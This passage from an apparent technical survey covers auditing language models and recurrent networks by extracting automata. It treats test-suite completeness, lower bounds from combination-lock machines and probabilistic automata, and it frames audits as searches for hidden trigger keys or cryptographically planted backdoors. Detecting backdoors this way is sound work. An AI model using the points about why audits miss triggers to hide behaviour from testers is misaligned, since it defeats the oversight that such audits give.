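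Zuurmond then repeated the extraction 200 times, and 119 runs gave an automaton that matched the intended language. With δ lowered to 0.01, the mistake no longer appeared. That change adds only 161 strings per round under the formula, which seems too few to explain the improvement. The same test accepted a finite automaton for palindromes, a language that no finite automaton can recognise. The automaton handled short strings well but rejected most of the longer ones. When Zuurmond lowered ε to 0.0001 and δ to 0.01, L* kept finding counterexamples until the five-minute time limit.

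### Test suites that allow for extra states

Engineers who test protocols and circuits often make an assumption about the system instead of choosing a distribution, usually that it has at most j more states than the hypothesis. They need an assumption because, as *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) points out, no set of tests is in general complete against all possible machines. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes this number of extra states as a measure of the uncertainty about the black box.

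Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 published what is now called the W-method, the first method for building a complete test suite under this assumption. If a system within the limit passes every test, it is equivalent to the hypothesis. Each test consists of a stored prefix that leads to one of the hypothesis's states, then an arbitrary string of up to j + 1 symbols, then a suffix from a set that separates every pair of states in the hypothesis. The suite contains every combination of these three parts.

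To see why this is enough, suppose the hypothesis has N states and the system passes. The N stored prefixes lead the system to N different states, because the system's answers to the suffixes differ from one prefix to another. At most j other states remain. Until all of them have been reached, some symbol leads from a state already reached to a new one, so every state lies within j symbols of a stored prefix. Adding one more symbol tests every move from every state, and adding the suffixes checks where each move leads.

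For the latch, the stored prefixes are ε, k and kr, and the suffixes are ε and r. The number of tests is therefore six times the number of strings of up to j + 1 symbols. (Some combinations produce the same string, so the real totals are somewhat lower.)

| Extra states allowed | Tests with 3 symbols | Tests with 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 300,006 |
| 1 | 78 | about 15 billion |
| 2 | 240 | about 750 trillion |
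| 9 | 531,438 | about 6 × 10⁴⁷ |

Each extra state multiplies the work by roughly the size of the alphabet, and the number of states in the hypothesis matters far less. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case total length of a test suite as proportional to s^(j+1) · N³, where s is the number of symbols, j is the number of extra states, and N is the number of states in the hypothesis.

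A small j is also hard to justify. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that every additional yes-or-no variable in a system can double its number of states. If the latch remembered ten more bits and used all of them in some later answer, it could have 3,072 states instead of three. The paper proposes assuming instead that every state of the system lies within a few symbols of a stored prefix, which allows the number of extra states to be exponentially large. The W-method's tests also work under this assumption, because the argument above used the number of extra states only to show that no state lies further away. The assumption is probably more natural for a chatbot, because it means that nothing new happens more than a few messages away from something the auditor has already seen. However, a long key breaks this assumption too.

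Such guarantees also depend on the kind of system. The proof above is for deterministic machines, and *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that for some other classes, the W-method and two of its refinements can miss faults unless the suffixes meet a stricter condition. Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013), in *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, write that such assumptions "express the gap between the success of a finite test campaign and conformance". An auditor testing a language model from outside cannot check that this gap is small.

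### Combination locks

No test suite can avoid the exponential growth. Edward Moore explained why in 1956 with machines that work like combination locks. Such a machine gives the same output until it receives the right sequence, and a wrong symbol undoes any progress.

Suppose the hypothesis has one state and rejects everything. For every sequence of j symbols, there is a lock with j extra states that opens only on that sequence. Each of these s^j locks behaves like the hypothesis until it opens, so a complete suite must open all of them. Each symbol the auditor sends can complete at most one sequence of length j, so the suite must contain at least s^j symbols in total.

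The same reasoning explains why membership queries alone are not enough to learn every DFA efficiently. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) notes that this holds even if the learner knows the maximum number of states, so the states of a small system can still be hard to find.

If the latch's key is three consecutive tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, its minimal DFA has only five states, but there are 125 trillion possible keys. An auditor who tried one key per query, at a thousand queries a second, would need almost 4,000 years to try them all.

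The auditor can test many candidate keys at once, because this latch stays open after the key appears. A single text of about 100,000 tokens contains about 100,000 three-token sequences, and one request at the end tests all of them. This reduces the number of queries to 1.25 billion, but the auditor still has to send about 125 trillion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost 125 million dollars, and one more token in the key would multiply the cost by 50,000. If the key works only at the start of a conversation, packing many candidates into one text doesn't help.

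### Learning from transcripts

Some auditors can't choose the strings and may have only a log of inputs and answers from which to infer the automaton. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, prove that an efficient way to learn finite automata from random examples would break several well-known public-key cryptosystems.

In such a cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. Anyone can therefore produce as many labelled examples as they like by encrypting random bits and labelling each encrypted bit with the original. If the encrypted bit is in a suitable form, an automaton of moderate size with the private key built in can decrypt it. A learner that could predict the labels of new examples could therefore decrypt messages without the private key. The result holds whatever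 form the learner's hypothesis takes, so it also applies to training a neural network on the log instead of fitting an automaton.

This result concerns the worst case: no efficient method works for all automata and all distributions, though a particular log may still be useful. With membership queries, L* can efficiently learn any DFA, in the approximate sense that Angluin's formula guarantees, using random tests in place of the teacher. The queries reveal structure that random examples can hide, and the random tests provide counterexamples that the learner may not find by itself. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) proves that random examples alone and membership queries alone remain insufficient even when each answer also reveals which next symbols could still lead to an accepted string.

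Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that whoever trains a model can also use cryptography to hide a behaviour in it deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can find that behaviour by queries.

### Narrowing the search

These lower bounds apply when the trigger could be any sequence of tokens. The 125 trillion figure counts every sequence of three tokens, including many that no one would type. Somebody who plants a trigger needs it to appear in ordinary use, which favours names, dates, web addresses and odd but memorable phrases. An auditor can test a million such phrases, at about three tokens each, with some thirty texts of 100,000 tokens, provided the phrases don't interfere with one another. The result covers only the phrases tested. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* also narrows the possibilities, but in a formal setting, and proves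 that particular test suites are complete if the system meets additional conditions.

If the auditor groups messages into ten kinds, a W-method suite for the three-state latch needs only 66,666 tests to allow for three extra states. But the auditor has to pick one or a few messages to represent each kind, and can miss a trigger phrase in a message that was grouped with harmless ones.

Real conversations are a better source of random tests than random tokens. If the auditor samples from actual use, ε limits how often users will encounter behaviour that the automaton gets wrong. For a service with ten million conversations a day, ε = 0.001 allows up to 10,000 such conversations daily. To have a 99% chance of sampling at least one instance of something that happens once in a million conversations, the auditor needs about 4.6 million samples. This is feasible, and it gives good evidence about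 states that ordinary users might reach by accident, but much weaker evidence about a password that its owner hasn't used yet. If the owner has used it, the log may contain it, and the auditor can replay logged conversations with a restricted request added at the end.

Partial access to the system's internals can help most of all, because it suggests where to look. For ordinary software, testers use fuzzing, which makes small changes to known inputs and keeps the ones that make the program run new code. A neural network performs much the same operations on every input, so there is usually no new code to find. The auditor can use the network's hidden vectors instead, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did to search for counterexamples in recurrent networks. If the hypothesis merges two prefixes but the network's vectors after them are far apart, that pair is a good one to test with more suffixes.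 The vectors alone can't show whether the prefixes lead to different states, so the auditor still has to find a suffix that separates them.

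## What did extraction from recurrent networks find?

Recurrent networks are the easiest neural networks to extract automata from. A network trained to accept or reject strings always gives the same answer for the same string, its alphabet is small, and the researcher can restart it for each query. The researcher also usually knows the correct automaton, having trained the network on a language with a known minimal DFA. Chatbots meet few of these conditions. Even so, the methods people now apply to language models largely grew out of the work on recurrent networks, and they share some of its problems.

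### Grouping the hidden vectors

In 1989 Cleeremans and colleagues found that the hidden vectors of a small recurrent network, trained on a regular language, formed clusters resembling the states of a DFA. Giles and colleagues turned this into an extraction method in 1992, and Omlin and Giles developed it further in 1996. The researcher divides the range of each component of the hidden vector into equal intervals, which splits the vector space into cells, and treats each cell as a state. Starting from the network's initial vector, a program tries each symbol separately and records which cell the resulting vector falls into. It repeats this from each new cell, but not from cells it has already visited. The first vector to land in a cell determines whether that state accepts and where its transitions lead.

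The method works only if vectors in the same cell behave alike. Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number that starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each symbol until it reaches 1, and the network accepts once the number is 1. It accepts exactly the strings of ten or more symbols, so its minimal DFA has eleven states. If the researcher divides the range into ten or fewer intervals, two successive values share a cell. The program draws a loop at that cell and never records an accepting state, so the extracted automaton rejects every string. With eleven intervals, the automaton is correct.

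John Kolen objected in 1994 that such methods can return illusory finite-state descriptions. Tiny differences between hidden vectors can grow as the network reads more input, so two vectors in the same cell may develop quite differently, and grouping them into cells hides this. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) also note in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* that the procedure yields a DFA for any network and any finite partition. Extracting a finite automaton is therefore not evidence that the network behaves like one.

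Giles and colleagues judged their extracted automata against the language the networks were trained to recognize. They reported that some automata classified unseen strings better than the networks they came from. This is useful for learning the language, but an auditor who wants to know what the network does must count each such improvement as an error, because the automaton and the network disagree on that string.

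Omlin and Giles worked with networks of eight hidden numbers. With 50 hidden numbers, dividing each number's range into just two intervals gives 2⁵⁰ cells, more than a quadrillion. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on networks with 50 to 500 hidden numbers, it produced automata of up to about 100,000 states, and many of these lacked the moves needed to read long strings. Other researchers used clustering algorithms such as k-means, which sorts the vectors of hidden numbers into clusters. Clustering gives much smaller automata, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters, usually by trying several and keeping the most accurate automaton.

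### L* with a second hypothesis

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, apply L* to a recurrent network. They answer membership queries by running the network on the string. For equivalence queries, they compare L*'s proposed automaton with a second one, built by Omlin and Giles's procedure from a coarse partition of the network's hidden vectors. If the two automata disagree on a string, running the network on that string shows which one is wrong.

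The partition starts with a single cell. A program explores the network from its initial vector, follows the same symbols through L*'s hypothesis automaton, and records which hypothesis state goes with which cell. If the network and the hypothesis classify a prefix differently, L* uses that prefix as a counterexample to improve the hypothesis.

The program may also find two prefixes that share a cell but lead to different hypothesis states. Since L*'s hypothesis is minimal, it accepts some suffix from one of those states and rejects it from the other. The program runs the network on both prefixes followed by that suffix. If either output contradicts the hypothesis, L* gets a counterexample. If both outputs match it, the network treats the two prefixes differently, so the program splits their cell with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with as wide a margin as possible.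 It then resumes exploring.

Suppose a network has learned the latch and L* has proposed the right three states, but the partition still has one cell. The prefixes ε and k share that cell, while the hypothesis puts ε in Locked and k in Open. The suffix r separates those states, so the program runs the network on r and kr. The network rejects r and accepts kr, as the hypothesis predicts, so the program splits the cell. If the network had rejected kr, the program would have given kr to L* as a counterexample.

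L* uses only black-box queries here, and disagreements are settled the same way. The hidden vectors are used only in the search for counterexamples. A poor partition can make that search miss a counterexample, but it can't add a false state to the automaton, because L* still requires a distinguishing suffix for every pair of states. This answers half of Kolen's objection. The other half still applies to the prefixes that the automaton merges, because the program stops when the partition yields no more conflicts. Weiss and colleagues state that this does not guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network.

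To avoid stopping too early, the method makes its first split along about ten dimensions at once, which allows up to 1,024 cells, and checks some known or random strings before accepting a hypothesis. When Weiss and colleagues removed these safeguards, the program accepted most first hypotheses immediately. For languages with five or ten states, the extracted automata in nearly every setting had about two states on average, and they agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of test strings.

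### Results on small languages

The usual benchmark is the Tomita languages, seven languages over two symbols whose minimal DFAs have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for all seven in under two seconds each. In the 2018 experiments on random languages with up to ten states, 36 of 54 extractions produced an automaton for exactly the language used in training. In one case the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

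The journal version repeats this on a larger scale, with 180 networks trained on 30 random languages. The networks are LSTMs and GRUs, two common recurrent designs with gates that control what the hidden vector keeps. The averages below are for languages with three symbols and ten states, with each extraction limited to 30 seconds.

| Network | Hidden size | Network's test accuracy | States extracted | Agreement on strings of length 1,000 | Seconds |
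|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 88% | 31 |
| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 99% | 21 |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 16 |
| GRU | 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 92% | 29 |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 100% | 14 |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 12 |

The networks with the largest hidden states gave the smallest automata, because they had learned their languages best. The size of a network's hidden state is therefore a poor guide to its number of behavioural states. k-means did about as well as query learning on GRUs trained on five-state languages, but the automata it extracted from the smallest LSTMs in the table agreed with the networks on only about two thirds of strings.

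Success here means that the extracted automaton agrees with the network, which is the right standard for an audit. But Weiss and colleagues measured this agreement only on training strings and on random strings of a few lengths.

### Perfect test scores and large automata

The three most instructive networks in the 2018 paper made no mistakes on their training or test data. One recognised simple email addresses. Another accepted strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them. The third recognised simple lists in JSON, a common data format. Weiss and colleagues ran each extraction for 400 seconds.

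| Task | Training and test strings | States needed for the task | States extracted | A string the network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses (LSTM) | 42,000 | 13 | 134 | 5x.nem |
| Digits in order (LSTM) | 22,000 | 7 | 118 | aca11 |
| JSON lists (GRU) | 22,000 | 6 | 441 | [0,F |

None of these strings is a near miss. The first has no @ sign, the second has no digit above 1, and the third has an unclosed bracket.

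In the digits task, L* proposed the correct seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds. That automaton agreed with the network on all 22,000 training and test strings, since both classified every one correctly. An auditor who checked it only on those strings would have accepted it. The program kept searching and, about 85 seconds later, found a string on which the two disagreed, aca11. The automaton then grew to 118 states.

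L* adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so the extra states reflect real differences in the network's behaviour. The network in the digits task therefore has at least 118 behavioural states, and probably more, because the extraction ran out of time. Such a lower bound holds even if the automaton predicts badly. The 134-state automaton for email addresses did little better than chance on the training strings, but the network still distinguishes the automaton's 134 representative prefixes.

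Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent". They conclude that one should be extremely cautious in treating good test-set results as evidence of what a network has learned.

### Extraction without the hidden vectors

An auditor who can only send strings can't use a partition of hidden vectors. In 2018, Mayr and Yovine proposed using random strings instead, which work as well for the Tomita languages, though somewhat more slowly. Weiss and colleagues then compared the two approaches on balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them. No DFA recognises this language, so each hypothesis is right only up to some depth of nesting. In 400 seconds, the search guided by hidden vectors reached depth eight on both an LSTM and a GRU. Random strings reached depth three on the LSTM and two on the GRU, because they seldom contain deeply nested parentheses that balance.

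But some black-box tests work better than random strings. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) used the hypothesis automaton to plan the test strings, as engineers do in conformance testing. They found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had produced. At least for small languages, choosing test strings carefully can make up for having no access to the hidden vectors.

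The same group won the 2023 TAYSIR competition, in which teams extracted simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) reports their results for eleven networks that accept or reject strings. Five behaved like automata with two to nine states. Three others did not behave like finite automata, but approximations of them had error rates of 0.014% or lower on data the team had not seen. The team found no structure in another network, and running the algorithm longer did not improve accuracy. In a second track, the networks returned probabilities, which the team sorted into 10 to 200 intervals.

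The remaining two networks and one of the five small ones show that error rates only loosely constrain the number of states. For one of the two, an automaton with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12%, and one with 7,708 states had an error rate of 0.075%. For the other, an automaton with 18 states had an error rate of 0.0002%, or two strings in a million, but stronger tests found many counterexamples and the automaton grew substantially. For the small network, an eight-state automaton had perfect accuracy until stronger tests revealed ten states.

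The 18-state automaton is an excellent answer for a competition that rewards accurate, simple models, but an auditor looking for hidden state would care more about the counterexamples. In a later thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) also considers what level of abstraction would let these techniques scale to networks trained on natural language.

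### State merging and longer training

State merging starts with many states and combines them, whereas L* starts with one and adds more as the answers require. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) take a set of strings, query the network on every prefix, and build a tree with one node per prefix. They then merge two nodes if the network gives the same answer for both and its hidden vectors for them point in nearly the same direction. Finally, they minimise the resulting automaton.

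With 300 strings of length ten, this method recovered the first six Tomita languages from all five random samples. For the seventh, it found the correct automaton in three of the five, and average accuracy was 99.6%. The method needs the hidden vectors but no equivalence queries, and Kolen's objection applies to it. With a loose threshold for "nearly the same direction", a network trained on the second Tomita language yielded an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With a strict threshold, the automaton had many redundant states, and minimising it gave the correct two-state automaton.

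Nearness also allows some difference, so x can be near y and y near w without x being near w. The result can then depend on which nodes the program merges first. Merrill and Tsilivis acknowledge this, but expect a strict enough threshold to prevent it in practice.

Merrill and Tsilivis's most interesting result is that continued training can make the automaton easier to extract, even after a network reaches perfect accuracy on held-out strings. Their networks reached that accuracy within one or two passes through the training data. For the sixth Tomita language, they could extract the correct automaton from far fewer strings after 20 passes than from the same network after two. For the first six languages, the extracted automaton also tended to have fewer states before minimisation as training continued. Since the networks' measured behaviour was already perfect, the extra training mainly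 changed how many internal states represented the same behavioural state.

Merrill and Tsilivis tentatively suggest that longer training pushes each value in a network's hidden state towards −1 or 1. A network whose hidden values can only be −1 or 1 is a finite automaton. If they are right, it may be easier to extract an automaton from a well-trained network than from a barely trained one with the same test score.

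### Does a second extraction give the same automaton?

Few of these studies set out to answer this question, but several contain evidence. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud) provides the best case. It replaces the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting vectors. The researchers trained an LSTM and a GRU with 16 hidden units on each of 27 small languages, and allowed ten seconds per extraction. For 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs, the automaton matched the network on every string of up to 15 symbols (or up to ten for languages with a three-symbol alphabet).

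They then repeated the LSTM extractions with k-means clusters as the starting partition. For all seven Tomita languages and ten other languages over two symbols, the second automaton had as many states as the first, never more than seven, and again matched the network perfectly. Trevisan and Williams's bound implies that two such automata, if they accept different languages, must disagree on some string of at most 13 symbols. So if the perfect scores are exact, both extractions found the same language each time.

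Extraction sometimes failed. For example, a deterministic automaton needs 32 states to recognize the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The LSTM had learned this language with 99% accuracy, but after ten seconds L* had found only 28 states, and its automaton agreed with the network on 68% of strings.

When extraction doesn't finish, the number of states depends on the time allowed, so two auditors could use the method correctly and report very different counts. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on languages with ten symbols and ten states, which the networks learned imperfectly, and repeated each extraction with longer time limits. For LSTMs with 50 hidden units, the extracted automata averaged 116 states after 50 seconds and 810 after 1,000 seconds. Their average agreement with the network on long strings rose only from 85% to 90%.

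The source of counterexamples also matters. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU as a language model on nested brackets of three kinds, and counted a string as accepted if the model gave each of its tokens, and the end of the string, a probability of at least 0.01. They then extracted automata from this network using three sources of counterexamples, with a limit of 400 seconds for each. A search guided by the network's hidden vectors produced a 26-state automaton that handled many nestings correctly, then one with 47 states as the search came across the network's mistakes. When they sampled long strings from the model instead, the first counterexample had 57 tokens, and L* never produced a second hypothesis. Sampling strings of at most ten tokens led to 23 successive automata, the last of which accepted ]]]}, a string the network rejects.

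## What counts as the same state when answers are probabilities?

When a network only accepts or rejects its input, it is obvious whether two answers are the same. A language model instead returns a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities may differ only slightly after two different prefixes, so an auditor has to decide how large a difference counts as a different state. We assume for now that the auditor can read the probabilities exactly rather than estimating them from sampled replies.

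### Automata that give probabilities

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA, is a DFA whose states carry probabilities instead of an accept or reject mark. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a finite set of states, a start state and two functions. The function π gives each state a probability distribution over the next symbol, which can be the end marker, and the function τ gives the next state for each state and symbol. Only the choice of symbol is random, since the current state and the symbol together determine the next state.

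Suppose a small language model generates strings of n, k and r, and r becomes more likely once a k has appeared. This probabilistic latch is a PDFA with two states.

| State | n | k | r | end | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | k leads to Open, n and r stay |
| Open | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | every symbol stays |

The string nkr has probability 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.006. There is no Granted state, because the answer is now the next-symbol distribution, and after a k that distribution doesn't depend on the last symbol.

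A membership query now returns the distribution after a chosen prefix. A suffix distinguishes two prefixes if appending it to each gives different distributions. The empty suffix distinguishes ε from k.

### Exact equality gives too many states

If the system is a PDFA, L* can treat each distribution as a separate kind of answer and otherwise run unchanged. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) explain in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* that this doesn't work for a trained recurrent network. The hidden vector consists of real numbers, so there is no limit on how many different vectors the network can reach or how many different distributions it can return.

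For example, a network trained on the probabilistic latch might give r a probability of 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5^m after m ordinary messages. After ten messages the excess over 0.1 is less than 0.00001. Yet no two values of m give the same probability, so n, nn, nnn and so on all lead to different behavioural states, and L* never stops. These states are real by the exact definition, but the one distinction an auditor cares about is whether a k has appeared, and the auditor has to ignore some differences in probability to keep the extra states from obscuring it.

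### Allowing small differences

Weiss and colleagues choose a threshold t and treat two distributions as matching if no symbol's probability differs by more than t. They compare next-symbol probabilities instead of whole-string probabilities because long strings all have tiny probabilities and would all match.

Their learner fills in a table, as L* does. The table's first columns are the single symbols and the end marker, so each row begins with a complete next-symbol distribution. The table is closed if every one-symbol extension of a stored prefix matches some stored prefix in every column. It is consistent if any two stored prefixes that match still match after the same symbol is added to both.

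The learner then groups the stored prefixes into states. All the prefixes in a group must match one another, and reading the same symbol after any of them must lead to the same group. A standard clustering algorithm produces the initial groups. The learner first splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol, then any group whose members don't all match. The second kind of split can create new cases where members of one group lead to different groups, so the learner checks for these once more. Each state gets the average of its members' distributions, weighted by how likely the prefixes are.

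In place of a teacher, the learner samples up to 500 strings from the network and from the hypothesis automaton, and compares the two models after every prefix of each string. The user can stop the learner at any time, and the automaton's probabilities will be within t of the network's for every prefix in the table.

One of its time-saving measures would be dangerous in an audit. In most of the experiments, the learner did not explore a symbol to which the network gave a probability below 0.01, and it ignored distinguishing suffixes that were equally unlikely. Weiss and colleagues did this to avoid "junk" states, which a network reaches through symbols that never appeared in that position during training. But a model would almost never write a secret key either, so the thresholds would keep the key out of the table. An auditor looking for a key has to set both thresholds to zero.

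### Why the grouping is not unique

With a threshold of 0.15, the probability 0.50 matches both 0.40 and 0.60, but 0.40 and 0.60 don't match each other. Matching is therefore a tolerance, a relation that is reflexive and symmetric but not always transitive, and it doesn't divide the prefixes into classes.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, use these three values to show the consequence in a model that writes only the symbol a. The probability of writing an a is 0.4 at the start, 0.5 after one a, and 0.6 after two or more. There are three ways to sort the distributions into groups whose members all match.

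| Grouping | States in the automaton |
|---|---|
| 0.4 alone, 0.5 alone, 0.6 alone | 3 |
| 0.4 with 0.5, 0.6 alone | 3 |
| 0.4 alone, 0.5 with 0.6 | 2 |

Grouping 0.4 with 0.5 does not reduce the number of states. Reading one more a after the prefixes ε and a gives a and aa, which are in different groups, so the learner still has to separate ε from a. Grouping 0.5 with 0.6 does reduce it, because every prefix with at least one a stays in that group whatever follows. So two auditors could query the same model with the same threshold, get exact answers and still report different numbers of states.

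The same thing happens in an example that Weiss and colleagues work through by hand, with a tolerance of 0.1. When the same suffix follows three different prefixes, the symbol *a* has probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The second prefix is within the tolerance of both others, and the program groups it with the first, although it is just as close to the third.

### One state or infinitely many?

In the example with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a single-state automaton that always gives 0.5 would be within 0.1 of every answer. The learner can't find it because 0.4 and 0.6 don't match and so can't share a state. Carrasco and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases, where an automaton is close to every answer but the learner can't find it.

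They compare two models that write only a's. The memoryless model always gives another a the probability 0.5. The counting model gives it 0.4 when the number of a's so far is on a certain list, and 0.6 otherwise. Any list whose gaps keep growing works, such as 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on. With a threshold of 0.15, the models match after every prefix.

All prefixes are alike in the memoryless model, but in the counting model no two prefixes whose lengths are on the list are alike. For example, appending three more a's to the prefixes of length 3 and 6 gives lengths 6, which is on the list, and 9, which isn't, so the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The same argument works for any two lengths on the list, because adding just enough a's to bring the shorter prefix to its next listed length leaves the longer one short of its own.

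Carrasco and colleagues call a model recognisable if some PDFA matches it after every prefix. They call it regular if its prefixes can be put into finitely many groups such that any two prefixes in a group match after every suffix, and adding the same symbol to both puts them in the same group again. If "matching" is a true equivalence between distributions, a model is regular exactly when it is recognisable. Under a tolerance, every regular model is still recognisable, but the counting model is recognisable without being regular. A one-state PDFA matches it after every prefix, yet any finite set of groups would have to put two of the listed lengths in the same group, which the definition of regular doesn't allow. A learner that builds such groups therefore can't learn the counting model, even though the one-state PDFA would be an acceptable answer.

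The theorem also limits what an audit can show. Even if an automaton predicts a model to within a tolerance, its number of states puts no upper limit on the number of the model's behavioural states. An auditor who found the one-state automaton, and checked that it was never wrong by more than 0.1, might conclude that the model carries nothing forward, even though the counting model has to keep track of its position in an endless sequence. A difference in probability such as 0.4 against 0.6 after the same suffix is still good evidence of two states, whatever grouping the auditor chooses.

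### Sorting the answers into fixed classes

Mayr and colleagues restore transitivity by sorting distributions into fixed classes before comparing them. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal bins. Each bin includes its lower boundary, and the last also includes 1. Two distributions belong to the same class if, for each symbol, their probabilities fall in the same bin.

Two prefixes x and y are then equivalent if, for every suffix z, the distributions after xz and yz belong to the same class. This is the Myhill–Nerode definition with class labels in place of accept and reject. It gives a true equivalence relation, and equivalent prefixes remain equivalent when the same symbol is appended to both, so the relation is a congruence. Its equivalence classes are the states of a unique automaton, the quotient. Carrasco and colleagues prove that no PDFA that agrees with the model on every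 class label has fewer states than the quotient. Each state of the quotient is labeled with a class of distributions, so to get an ordinary PDFA, the auditor picks any distribution from each state's class.

L* computes the quotient when it receives class labels as answers. It still never has more states than its target, and it stops if the quotient is finite. QuaNT, a version by Mayr and colleagues, replaces the table with a discrimination tree in which each node has one branch per class instead of two.

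Besides using bins, we can count two distributions as the same if they have the same r most probable symbols, rank the top r symbols in the same order, or give non-zero probability to the same symbols (the same support). In *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) apply three of these rules to a PDFA with five states. Its probabilities, in sixteenths, are as follows.

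| State | 0 | 1 | end | Above one half | Ranking | Top symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 3 | none | 0, 1, end | 0 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 3 | none | 1, 0, end | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 7 | none | end, 0, 1 | end |
| D | 4 | 2 | 10 | end | end, 0, 1 | end |
| E | 2 | 4 | 10 | end | end, 1, 0 | end |

With two bins, all five states remain distinct, although their distributions fall into only two classes. A and B are in the same class because all their probabilities are below one half. The suffix 11 distinguishes them because it leads from A to C, where the probability of ending is 7/16, and from B to E, where it is 10/16. Comparing rankings merges C with D and leaves four states. Comparing only the top symbol merges C, D and E and leaves three.

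All three counts are correct, each for a different question. Comparing only the top symbol may be enough for a model that always writes its most probable token. It would be a poor choice for a chatbot that samples its replies, because the probability of a harmful reply could rise from 0.01 to 0.4 without that reply becoming the most likely one. Support matters when software sets some probabilities to zero, for instance by restricting the model to its k most likely tokens. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) defines a congruence for this case whose quotient has no transitions of probability zero, and applies it to the language model GPT-2.

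### What fixed boundaries cost

Bins can put almost identical distributions in different classes. For example, two bins separate probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 but group 0.501 with 0.999. Weiss and colleagues had considered bins and noted that they might be "unnecessarily aggressive at the edges of the intervals". However, with κ bins, two distributions in the same class can't differ by more than 1/κ for any symbol, so seven bins are enough to keep the automaton within 0.15 of the model.

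The number of states can also fall and then rise again as the number of bins increases. The earlier model, which assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.6 to another a, has three states with two bins, because the boundary at 0.5 applies to both the probability of a and the probability of ending. With three bins, all these values lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so the model has one state. With seven bins it has three again. Adding bins is certain to preserve all the old distinctions only if the new boundaries include the old ones.

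Suppose the counting model's two probabilities are changed from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.499 and 0.501. With any even number of bins, the quotient has infinitely many states and the learner never stops, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.002. With three bins, the quotient has one state, and one state is also enough under a tolerance of 0.15.

The quotient is unique only once the auditor has fixed the classes. Auditors who choose the same bins will agree with one another, but their agreement doesn't show that the boundaries mean anything. It helps to report the probabilities behind each separation. If a suffix gives 0.1 after one history and 0.9 after another, almost any choice of bins will separate them. A difference between 0.499 and 0.501 may also be real, but it counts as a separation only if the auditor has put a boundary between those values.

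### Comparing whole strings up to a scale factor

*An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of L* that uses neither a tolerance nor bins. It assumes that a membership query returns the exact probability of a whole string, or more generally any weight that allows division. Two prefixes x and y are equivalent if the probabilities of xz and yz differ by the same factor for every suffix z.

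In the probabilistic latch, for instance, the lists for two suffixes begin like this:

| Prefix | followed by ε | followed by r | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 to 1 |
| n | 0.12 | 0.012 | 10 to 1 |
| k | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 to 1 |

The row for n is 0.6 times the row for ε. The factor 0.6 is the probability of writing n and doesn't affect what comes next, so the learner treats n and ε as leading to the same state. No single factor turns the row for ε into the row for k, so k leads to another state. The learner divides each row by its sum to remove the factor, then checks closure and consistency as Angluin's algorithm does.

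Being a constant multiple is a transitive relation, so the classical theory still applies. Pasti and colleagues prove that the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic weighted automaton. They also prove that their algorithm finds such an automaton in time proportional to at most N⁴M²s, for N states, s symbols and a longest counterexample of M symbols. However, the system must be exactly such an automaton. The algorithm cannot tolerate small discrepancies, so the network whose probability for r drifts towards 0.1 would again have infinitely many states. Pasti and colleagues report no experiments, and they expect that anyone studying a real language model may first have to simplify it.

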